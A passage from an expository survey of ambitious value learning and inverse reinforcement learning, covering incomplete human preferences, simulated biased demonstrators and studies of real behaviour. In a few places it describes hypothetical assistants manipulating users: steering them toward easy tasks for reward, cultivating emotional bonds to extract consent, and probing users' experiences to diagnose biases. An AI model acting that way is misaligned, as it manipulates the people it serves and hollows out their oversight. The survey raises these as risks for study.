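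Another commenter suggested that if experience changes values in understandable ways, an AI could learn the whole distribution of values that people might have. When asked what the AI would then optimise, the commenter pointed to Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia", a future that is much better by every value system people hold, even though those systems conflict. Shah thought that seemed right, but said that giving up on a single function still meant abandoning what he meant by the true human utility function.

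### Values with no common scale

A person may also be unable to rank two options even after thinking about them as much as is useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

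A preferential gap differs from a tie in that a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice. Someone who valued staying and emigrating exactly equally would emigrate if offered $100 to do so. Someone with a preferential gap between the two would take the money into account and still not know what to do. No utility function can represent this, because if staying and leaving have the same utility, leaving with an extra $100 must have a higher one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best represent those preferences approximately.

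Spizzirri puts the objection most strongly in *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted December 2025). He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. On this view, there are no right weights for the emigrant to find for freedom and security. Spizzirri concludes that the utility function assistance games try to estimate doesn't exist. He adds that keeping such an AI uncertain doesn't help, because its uncertainty covers only which utility function a person has, not whether the person has one.

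This last point is a good one, but it doesn't prove that people lack utility functions. Spizzirri says that Berlin's critique shows the assumption to be false, but elsewhere makes this conclusion conditional on Berlin being correct. Someone who can't decide whether to emigrate might have no answer or might not have found it yet, and the indecision would look much the same either way.

One could ask people how they want such conflicts resolved, as Ku and Armstrong do with preferences about preferences. Spizzirri answers that these preferences are values too and can conflict in the same way. But they don't always conflict. Someone torn between freedom and security may be quite sure they want to put their children's safety first.

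#### Must a rational person have complete preferences?

Some decision theorists reply that a person with gaps is open to exploitation, so a rational person would fill them. Suppose the emigrant has a right to stay (A) and someone offers to swap it for a right to leave (B). The emigrant has no preference between the two and accepts. Someone then offers to swap B for A−, a right to stay that costs $100. If there is also a gap between B and A−, the emigrant may accept again and end up where they started but $100 poorer. This kind of argument is called a money pump.

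Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt an answer from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which is that the person only has to refuse any option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up A for B, they refuse A− and keep B, so they lose nothing. Infante and colleagues make a similar point with the example of someone who never trades anything. No money pump can exploit this person, although no ordinary set of preferences explains their behaviour. Avoiding exploitation therefore doesn't require a complete ranking, so an AI can't assume that a careful thinker has one.

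### Ranking every possible course of action

In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah replied to the claim that people have no true utility function by arguing that one could in principle rank every sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Ambitious value learning aims to infer this function. The function exists as long as the ranking does, and Shah thought it very reasonable to agree that the ranking exists.

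The last step is easy, since a function can give 1 to the best sequence and 0 to all others. People's inconsistent choices aren't an obstacle either, because the function doesn't have to fit them. Someone who makes both of the usual choices in the Allais paradox could still have a best possible future.

But the commenter who had called Shah's idea of a best mistake model obscure also objected to this version, because "best" contained normative judgements that he did not know how to define. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively but maintained that, in principle, some way of ranking the sequences is best.

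So with this construction, the disagreement is about the ranking rather than the utility function. It answers the objection that people's choices violate the axioms, but not the other two. If values depend on the order of events, the woman with the inheritance will rank the sequences differently depending on which argument she has heard. If freedom and security have no common scale, the emigrant can't rank the sequences that begin with leaving against those that begin with staying.

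The function is also of little use when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an AI can choose between a plan that certainly leads to an excellent future and one that has a 1 per cent chance of the best future and a 99 per cent chance of disaster. If the best sequence has utility 1 and the rest have 0, the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.01. To avoid favouring the second plan, the ranking has to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes and obey the axioms, which many people's choices in the Allais paradox violate.

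### What an AI could do without a complete utility function

#### Use a partial ordering

An AI could choose to rank options only where the person's preferences are clear. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economists Bernheim and Rangel to rely on a person's choice between two things only if it stays the same however the options are presented. Suppose someone values a mug at $7.12 when selling it and $3.12 when choosing between a mug and money. The AI would sell the person's mug for $8 and buy them one for $3. At prices between $3.12 and $7.12, it would have no grounds to do either.

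For the emigrant, the AI could give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number, such as 4 to 7 for staying and 5 to 8 for leaving. A third country that offers neither freedom nor security might get 1 to 3. The AI would rule out the third country because its highest utility is below the lowest utility of either other option. It could then prepare for both remaining options and leave the decision to the emigrant.

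This respects preferential gaps, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is also safer. An AI that had filled the gap with its own number might persuade the person to leave before they had formed a preference. Similarly, an assistant that gets a reward of 1 for each easy task and 0.6 for each hard one can increase its total by persuading its user to ask for easy tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such an assistant complete preferences about how to do the tasks it is given, but no preference between one series of tasks and another. It would then have no reason to influence what the user asks for. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

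Spizzirri objects that a partial ordering only postpones the problem. When the AI has to act, it must pick one of the remaining options by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a human. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it favours the person who already owns the mug. Asking works well when a person is deciding where to live, but poorly for a system that makes millions of decisions over decades, which is the kind of system ambitious value learning is meant for.

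Inconsistency is less of a problem under this approach, because the AI ignores preferences that change with the presentation. If too few preferences remain, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people made when they could not think properly. But identifying those choices requires a mistake model.

#### Keep a range of utility functions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, adapting an earlier proposal, describes an AI that considers many utility functions at once. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) gives the example of an AI that is 3 per cent confident that function U₁ is correct, 17 per cent confident in U₂, and so on. The AI acts on the average of all the functions, weighted by its confidence in each.

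For the inheritance, suppose one function assigns the charity a utility of 10 and the relatives 0, while the other does the reverse. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the charity scores 6 and the relatives score 4, so the AI gives the money to charity. But doubling every number in the second function doesn't change the preferences it represents. The relatives would then score 8, and the AI would give them the money instead. Unless someone supplies a common scale for the two functions, the weights don't determine what the AI does.

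If the weights are degrees of confidence, there must also be a fact for them to be about. Petersen points out that the AI must judge the functions against a fixed background standard, which is therefore its real final goal. Bostrom's example is the goal of pursuing whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. The envelope's contents are settled before anyone opens it, so the AI can sensibly be 17 per cent confident that they describe a particular set of values. If the woman's values depend on which argument she hears first, there may be no settled fact about what they are. The weights could instead represent the share of her possible lives in which she holds each set of values, but treating her values as the result of a vote among those lives is a further normative assumption.

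Petersen adds that an AI that adjusts its goals as it learns about the world may drift towards goals that are easy to satisfy. He calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking.

#### Settle for a function that is good enough

An AI could also act on a single complete utility function without claiming that the person has it. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and do not object to it as long as nobody presents it as correcting errors. In one of their examples, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor can fit a consistent utility function to those answers and use it, just as an economist mapping unemployment may assign one home address to someone who has two.

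An AI of this kind would decide every case, including whether the emigrant should leave. This may be fine for everyday purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people readily trade quality against cost when they buy groceries, so a single scale represents those preferences well enough. But the emigrant has not accepted a trade between freedom and security, and the AI would be making it for them.

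Shah's hope that a nearly correct utility function would be good enough makes sense only if there is a true function to compare it with. If there isn't one, "good enough" has to mean something else, perhaps that the person would find the result acceptable however it was described and whichever arguments they had heard. This standard is weaker than Shah's, but it could still rule out many disasters.

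A function that is good enough now may also stop being good enough as the AI changes the world. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that must get consent before it takes important actions. When its designers wrote the rule, consent meant that the user said yes. After years of building an emotional bond with the assistant, the user may say yes to things they would never otherwise have approved. This still counts as consent under the rule, because the difference between free approval and approval the assistant has cultivated did not matter when the designers wrote it.

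Spizzirri accepts that regular updates help, but says that the AI still pursues a fixed target between them. He wants values to develop continuously through interaction, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable and that he has not proved that every fixed scheme must fail. His argument is weakest for limited tools under outside supervision, where he thinks a fixed specification is often adequate.

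Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop trying to find a person's overall utility function. They propose that an AI follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards. The emigrant's assistant would then help the emigrant think through the decision because that is what a good assistant does, whether or not the emigrant has a preference to discover.

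## Tests on simulated people whose values are known

A simulated person certainly has a utility function, because a programmer wrote it. The programmer also wrote the planner, so researchers can check what an AI infers about both. They can't do this with real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter can't assign someone a single bias to act on, and that if people are asked for their true reward functions, the same biases may distort their answers.

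### The café and the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) hardcoded two ways people fall short of rationality. People may hold false beliefs or discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. A naive discounter expects their future self to weigh rewards as they do now, while a sophisticated one expects their preferences to shift and plans around it.

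In the main example, someone crosses a grid to find lunch. The shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, which has another branch elsewhere on the grid. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut gives 8 on arrival, and the café meal gives 18 one step after arrival. From the start, the doughnut shop on the way is 6 steps away, the other branch is 5, and the café is 8. At the start, the café is worth 18/10 = 1.8 and the nearer doughnut 8/6, or about 1.3, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut is worth 8 and the café only 18/4 = 4.5. A naive discounter goes in, while a sophisticated one foresees this and takes a route that avoids the shop but is two steps longer. At the start, the café by that route is worth 18/12 = 1.5, which is still more than the nearer doughnut.

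The naive walk is an inefficient way to get either meal, so an observer who allows only for random slips has to conclude that the person is very erratic. The AI that Evans and colleagues built also considers different beliefs, both kinds of discounting and a range of values for k, and weighs every combination by Bayes' rule. If the person is naive, the café must be attractive enough for them to set out for it, but not enough for them to pass up the doughnut. With the numbers above, the café meal has to be worth between about 13 and 32.

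The AI can infer that a person prefers the option they chose less often. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The AI gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues checked this answer against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided, but even an equal split is far from what one would expect if people simply counted visits. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both the naive and the sophisticated walk. Without that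 evidence, people more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop.

This agreement suggests that the AI's normative assumptions were roughly the ones people use. It doesn't show that those assumptions are correct, and Evans and colleagues listed a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Learning the planner instead of writing it

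Evans and colleagues had to write each bias into the AI by hand, which is hard for biases that nobody has described. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data.

The tests used randomly generated 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. A move sometimes failed and sent the demonstrator sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one that underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one that overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose moves by the Boltzmann formula, making twelve in all. The AI had 8,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator.

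#### The value iteration network

To plan perfectly on such a grid, a program can use value iteration. It starts with rough values for all the squares and repeatedly recalculates them with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in square s, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and T is the probability of ending up in square s′. The sum runs over all the squares the action might lead to, and the maximum is over the next action, a′. Each round carries news of a reward one step further across the grid.

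The calculation is the same at every square and involves only nearby squares, so a neural network can imitate it by applying one small filter across the whole grid and then taking the maximum over actions. A value iteration network repeats this step, ten times in this experiment. Training sets the numbers in the filter, so it can distort the planning, for example by making slips seem rarer than they are.

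Researchers who know the rewards can learn the demonstrator's planner by adjusting such a network until it reproduces the demonstrator's moves. If they already have the planner, they can hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the moves match.

#### The added assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many pairs of planner and rewards produce the same moves, so adjusting the planner and the rewards together can't show which pair is right. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. This assumption doesn't settle the matter, because someone who consistently minimises −R also plans in the same way everywhere, and makes the same moves as someone who maximises R. So they tried two further assumptions.

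In the first version, the researchers give the AI the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. It learns the planner from those and then infers the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, they give it no rewards but assume the demonstrator is close to optimal. Before using any demonstrations, they train the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. The AI then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

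Shah discussed both assumptions in a podcast interview with Filan (2020). Filan found the second a strange way to express a belief about people, because its strength depends on the length of training and the step size. He suggested a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner, and Shah agreed that this seemed better. On the first assumption, Filan mentioned that economists sometimes pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility, so the experimenter knows the reward function for that task. This method works only for tasks that experimenters can set up and pay for.

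### How well the learned planners did

To score each method, Shah and colleagues computed the optimal policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. For comparison, they inferred rewards with the same network trained to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. They also tried assuming a near-optimal demonstrator and replacing the network with an exact planner based on value iteration. The first two columns below are averages of their results for individual demonstrators.

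| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learn them together without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
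| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But for noiseless demonstrators, learning did no better than assuming optimality. An observer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and picked the matching assumption, would have averaged 85.7 per cent. Learning from a near-optimal start did only slightly better, so this method may have gained more from adapting to noise than from identifying systematic biases.

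Knowing some rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The AI that learned from known rewards scored 98.5 per cent on the naive discounter and 98.8 per cent on the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 per cent for the AI that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Shah told Filan he had expected known rewards to help much more overall.

The scoring is also fairly lenient. According to Shah, it mostly depended on finding the most valuable square in the grid. A biased demonstrator who dithers on the way but ends up there still reveals its location, and an AI that goes straight there and stays will score well even if it misjudges the value of most other squares. An ambitious value learner can't expect success in the real world to depend mostly on finding one best outcome.

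### Good predictions from useless values

The version with no near-optimal start scored exactly 2.6 per cent on each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on whose behaviour it had seen. An AI that optimised random rewards would score about zero, because rewards and penalties were roughly balanced.

Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and asked each method to predict the demonstrator's moves on the new grid. It came first for at least nine of the twelve demonstrators. These are the results for the optimal one:

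| Method | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learn together without a near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Learn together from a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

A developer who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have ended up with useless values. The best values came from the exact planner, which predicted little better than a random guess among the five possible moves. Shah and colleagues note that several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult, but the neural networks faced the same ties and predicted much more accurately.

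The first row is what we would expect from Christiano's argument about prediction. During training, the planner and the rewards only have to produce the right moves together, so the rewards can take a form that only the learned planner can interpret. They then become meaningless when the AI discards that planner and pursues them as well as it can. Testing on new grids doesn't expose the problem, because those tests still use the learned planner.

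### Does approximate planning cost more than learning gains?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the disadvantage of using a neural network as a planner was much greater than the benefit of learning the bias. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, on which the exact planner scored 98.1 per cent. In the text, they compare this with 86.9 per cent for learning from known rewards and 86.2 per cent for learning from a near-optimal start. Their full table gives 88.5 per cent for the near-optimal start and 86.2 per cent for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn, so they probably quoted the wrong column. With either figure, the methods that used the network scored about 10 to 12 percentage points lower than the exact planner.

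Learning scored about 7 points higher than assuming Boltzmann rationality from a near-optimal start, and 10 points higher with known rewards. "Dwarfed" seems too strong for that difference. The exact planner also had the advantage of a correct model, since it assumed near-optimal behaviour and the demonstrator was optimal. On the noisy version of the same demonstrator, it scored 8.7 per cent, while both learning methods scored about 91 per cent. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was lower than that of either learning method.

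The published comparison doesn't include an exact planner that assumes the right kind of noise, which would be needed to settle the question for noisy demonstrators. Shah thought such a planner would do better than the network version. So the claim is well supported for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner led by about 9 points, and plausible but untested for noisy ones.

#### Leaving the planner out

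If the network's planning is the weak point, an AI could try to infer values without a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collected examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards and trained a network to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour. The first part of the network condenses a few recordings of behaviour into a short summary. The second part uses that summary to predict the reward in a given state of the world. Training reduces the average error of those predictions.

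Schwarzer and colleagues report near-perfect results on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that the approximate planner had indeed limited the earlier method. Their method also works with continuous movement, which they tested on simulated robot arms that had to reach for objects or pick them up and place them. They prove that with enough data it gives the best estimate the behaviour allows, provided that the behaviour it is applied to comes from the same source as the behaviour it was trained on.

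That condition matters when two kinds of people behave alike. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 simulated people who all eat cake on seven evenings out of ten. For 600 of them, cake is better than fruit by 1. For the other 400, fruit is better by 1, but they give in to temptation. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction for a new person with this record is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of cake. With 400 of the first kind and 600 of the second, it would have been 0.2 in favour of fruit. The proportions in the training data therefore serve as a normative assumption, and for real people somebody would have to know what those proportions are.

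### What mistakes can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the value iteration formula at a time. For example, changing the probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control, while shortening the planning horizon gives myopia. They tested each kind, at various strengths, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The AI knew exactly how the person was irrational and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function.

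For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, an AI with enough data learned more at one or more strengths than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Strong optimism gave the best results, but many extreme settings made inference worse.

A person's errors can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who prefers cake to fruit and never makes mistakes will choose cake every night, whether its utility is higher by 1 or by 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with b = 1 chooses cake on 73 per cent of nights in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, so the AI can tell how much better cake is for them. But the AI can infer this only if it already knows b.

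Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging between two cars. Each driver gave one of four possible weights to keeping up their speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the AI learned almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which gave the AI about half the information it needed to identify the weight.

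The benefit disappears if the AI has the wrong model. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. For example, a myopic person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one farther away. An AI that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant reward can't be much larger.

Filan suggested that the variety of human biases might be a reason to use the Boltzmann model, since it assumes so little. Shah mostly agreed, but added that the model would treat any systematic mistake as something the person wanted, which is the mistake the AI makes about the myopic walker.

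Chan and colleagues found that an AI that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An AI also did better if it knew that a person was myopic but had the wrong formula for their myopia. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they did not test this with real people.

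### Newer simulations of attention, memory and learning

More recent work has used more realistic biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. Each driver picks a set of objects to keep in mind, weighing how well the resulting plan would work against the effort of tracking more objects. A bias makes some objects more or less likely to be in the set. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to ignore ice.

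The AI estimated biases about ice and traffic cones fairly well from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers, but did worse on biases about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was 100, compared with 10 for a cone, so drivers had a strong reason to notice the cars whatever their bias, and the bias seldom affected what they did. An AI may therefore have the least evidence about the lapses of attention that would do the most harm.

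Banerjee and colleagues also chose a road on which ordinary IRL should struggle. A driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two patches about equally often. The IRL program fitted this behaviour by adding a bonus for driving on ice, and could also adjust the driver's noise and discount factor. Even so, its best imitation mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. These poor predictions showed that the model was wrong, whereas in Shah and colleagues' experiment the worst inferred values came with the best predictions.

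In another test based on recorded traffic scenes, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three attention biases for each of 215 simulated drivers. In all of these experiments, the AI was given the reward function and had to infer only the bias. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) treats imperfect memory in a similar way. Its algorithm estimates how a simulated agent's memory fails while observing the agent's actions. The paper assumes that the agent and the observer both know how the environment works, and it acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

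An AI can also find biases that aren't there. Psychologists often model learning from experience as adjusting an estimate after each result, with one learning rate for good news and another for bad. A higher rate for good news counts as a positivity bias, which researchers have reported in many experiments on people and animals. *Bias or Optimality* (2025) applied this model to simulated agents that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is the statistically correct way to learn. The fitted model still showed positivity and confirmation biases. A value learner that relied on this result would correct for mistakes people had not made.

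*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether an observer can identify a user's bias from behaviour at all. Its method actively probes the user, adapting techniques developed for tampering with a learner's rewards. An assistant that manipulates what people experience to diagnose their biases raises the concern about manipulation in a new form, even if it does so to learn what they want.

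### The experimenters chose the answers

The AI in most of these studies had an advantage that it wouldn't have with real people, because the experimenters chose the values and biases and usually designed the AI to look for biases of that kind. Banerjee and colleagues' program estimated the strength of the same three biases that had generated the driving. Evans and colleagues' program already contained both kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Success in such a test shows that an AI can recover the answer when it is among the possibilities the AI considers. Shah and colleagues' learned planner came closest to avoiding this limitation, but it still needed one of two extra assumptions, and the experimenters made every demonstrator plan consistently from grid to grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

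Shah told Filan in 2020 that he was fairly confident that inferring a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He also said he would not bet on the paper mattering at all for aligning very capable AI. He still thought an AI assistant would have to infer preferences, but mostly from reading, asking questions and checking its plans with people.

Language models can serve as demonstrators whose biases no one programmed. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 personas, with instructions about how much to care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict, such as sharing a limited resource. The researchers used the models' choices to infer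 both their preferences and several sources of error, including planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random.

The inferred preferences broadly matched the personas, and a description fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks didn't reliably predict what the models did in the games. Abels and colleagues also found that some inferred preferences didn't match the personas, and that these mismatches varied with the model and the game. The mismatches are harder to interpret than an error in a gridworld, because the instructions show only what the researchers asked the model to value. If a model told to protect the environment appears to care mostly about its own payoff, the inference may be wrong, or the model may not have adopted the values it was given.

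## Evidence from real people and deployed products

Real people don't have a programmed reward function that researchers can look up, so researchers have to check their inferences about what a person wants against something they can observe. Suppose an AI watches someone spend an evening on short videos and infers that the person values them. Researchers could test whether the inferred reward function predicts what the person watches the next evening. Or they could ask the person the next morning whether they were glad they watched, or beforehand how they would like to spend the time.

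Each of these checks depends on its own assumption. Predicting choices held out from model fitting tests the planner and the reward function only as a pair, and Shah and colleagues' simulations showed that such a pair can predict well when its rewards are useless. Later satisfaction is a good check if people judge an evening more accurately afterwards than at the time, and stated preferences are a good check if people know what they want and say so honestly.

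### Habits in a cooking game

The Boltzmann model treats each of a person's mistakes as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the goal of reaching the office is already specified, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because the earlier choices don't affect its forecast.

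Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential formula to whole policies instead of single journeys. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to exp(β × J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and β sets how strongly people favour better policies. Suppose the model starts with a 60 per cent chance that the person's habit is route B, 30 per cent for A and 10 per cent for C, and that people follow their habit on 90 per cent of days and take each of the other routes on 5 per cent. After four days of route A, Bayes' rule makes a habit of A almost certain, so the predicted probability of route A on day five is about 90 per cent.

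The test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup. Each game lasted less than three minutes, and at each moment the models had to predict a player's next action from that player's earlier actions in the game. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing. The habit model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate people on a separate set of human games.

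This result is about prediction, because Laidlaw and Dragan gave the players' goal, delivering soup, to every model that needed a reward function. They argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone. That is a good reason to distrust the Boltzmann model, but it doesn't show that the habit model would recover the right reward, a question they left to future work. Someone who takes route A every day may be stuck in a habit or may like the park on the way. If a model can explain more behaviour as habit, that behaviour provides less evidence of what the person wants.

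### How far ahead people look

Ordinary IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume instead that people look a limited distance ahead, which depends on the situation. They tested this on two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road, scoring points for progress and losing them for collisions. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake all the other cars before crashing or running out of fuel.

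Their method builds on adversarial IRL, which trains two programs against each other. One acts in the simulator, the other learns to distinguish its actions from those of real people, and the second program's outputs yield a reward function. Kim and colleagues trained four acting programs for each task, all sharing one reward function. Each adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a rough learned estimate for all later rewards. On the highway, the explicit part covered 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, depending on the program. A further network weights the four programs according to the current situation.

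The table gives the share of people's actions that each method predicted correctly, on maps and traffic scenarios that it had not trained on.

| Method | Infers a reward function | Crossing the road | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | Yes | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning distance for everything | Yes | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning distance fixed within each episode | Yes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
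| Planning distance varies with the situation | Yes | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | No | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| Direct imitation | No | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the distance from moment to moment added 3 to 4 percentage points over fixing it for each episode. But direct imitation still predicted best on the first task, and on the highway it tied with a simple rule that doesn't model what drivers want.

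The new method predicted behaviour better than the standard method but inferred much the same values. The two methods' reward functions had a correlation of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, and separate training runs of a single method agreed with each other only about as well. The improvement was mostly in the planner. For example, both methods inferred a reward that favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten combinations of road position and distance from the nearest car, whereas people more often stood still in six of them. The new method attributes some of this waiting to foresight, since someone who steps out now may be hit in two seconds. This explanation is sensible, but the agreement of two methods with similar assumptions can't confirm it.

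In their one outside check on the planner, Kim and colleagues compared the inferred planning distances with participants' questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsiveness. People whose planning distance varied less tended to be more anxious, but the link was weak and no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task scores. More impulsive drivers changed their planning distance more when they came up behind another car. That link was stronger, but the measure it relied on was not very stable from one training run to the next. Both correlations concern how people plan, so they don't show whether the inferred rewards are right.

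### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. They estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to trade in a car, and use them to predict what would happen under a different policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and conclude that they use nearly the same mathematics and face the same obstacle, which is that behaviour doesn't determine both what people want and what they believe.

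Suppose a person can be in 10 situations and has 3 options in each. A complete description of how often they choose each option contains 20 independent numbers. Their beliefs about how likely each option is to lead to each situation contain 270, and their rewards add more. Researchers therefore have to fix most of these unknowns by assumption to get an answer.

One could also ignore beliefs and set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function fits any behaviour perfectly. It differs from the true reward function because it also includes whatever the person expects to gain later. An AI that used it would take a student's many hours of revision as a sign that revision is pleasant. The error doesn't affect predictions while the surroundings stay the same, but if the university abolished exams, the AI would expect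 the student to keep revising.

Economists studying professional tennis assumed that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. They could then infer what servers believe about the effect of aiming in different directions, and they concluded that distorted beliefs make servers play less well than they could. Studies of preferences usually assume instead that people's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust note that newer methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, make the same assumption implicitly. The assumption is doubtful for people choosing a pension if even tennis professionals are wrong about their own serves.

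Economists can estimate preferences from one group of people and predict how another group will respond when an experimenter changes the incentives, which is a harder test than predicting more of the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, one of them from 2026, in which such predictions were accurate. This kind of success rules out many wrong reward functions, including the one in which revision is a pleasure. It can't rule out the exact negatives in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because a person who wanted the opposite and always chose what they wanted least would respond to the new incentives in the same way.

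A study of car taxes in Denmark estimated what Danes want from their cars, using choices made while taxes on new cars were very high. It then calculated that cutting those taxes and raising the fuel tax would reduce pollution, increase revenue and leave most people better off. The first two results are predictions that officials could check by measurement if Denmark changed its taxes. They could not measure whether people were better off in the study's sense, which is a claim about values, because that result depends on the estimated preferences and so on the assumption that buyers choose well by their own standards.

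### Information missing from clinical records

An observer can also mistake good decisions for bad ones because the records are incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine two treatments. Treatment A is right for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is right for everyone else. Doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits it. Ordinary IRL then infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors' choices were mistakes. An AI that acted on this would give B to everyone.

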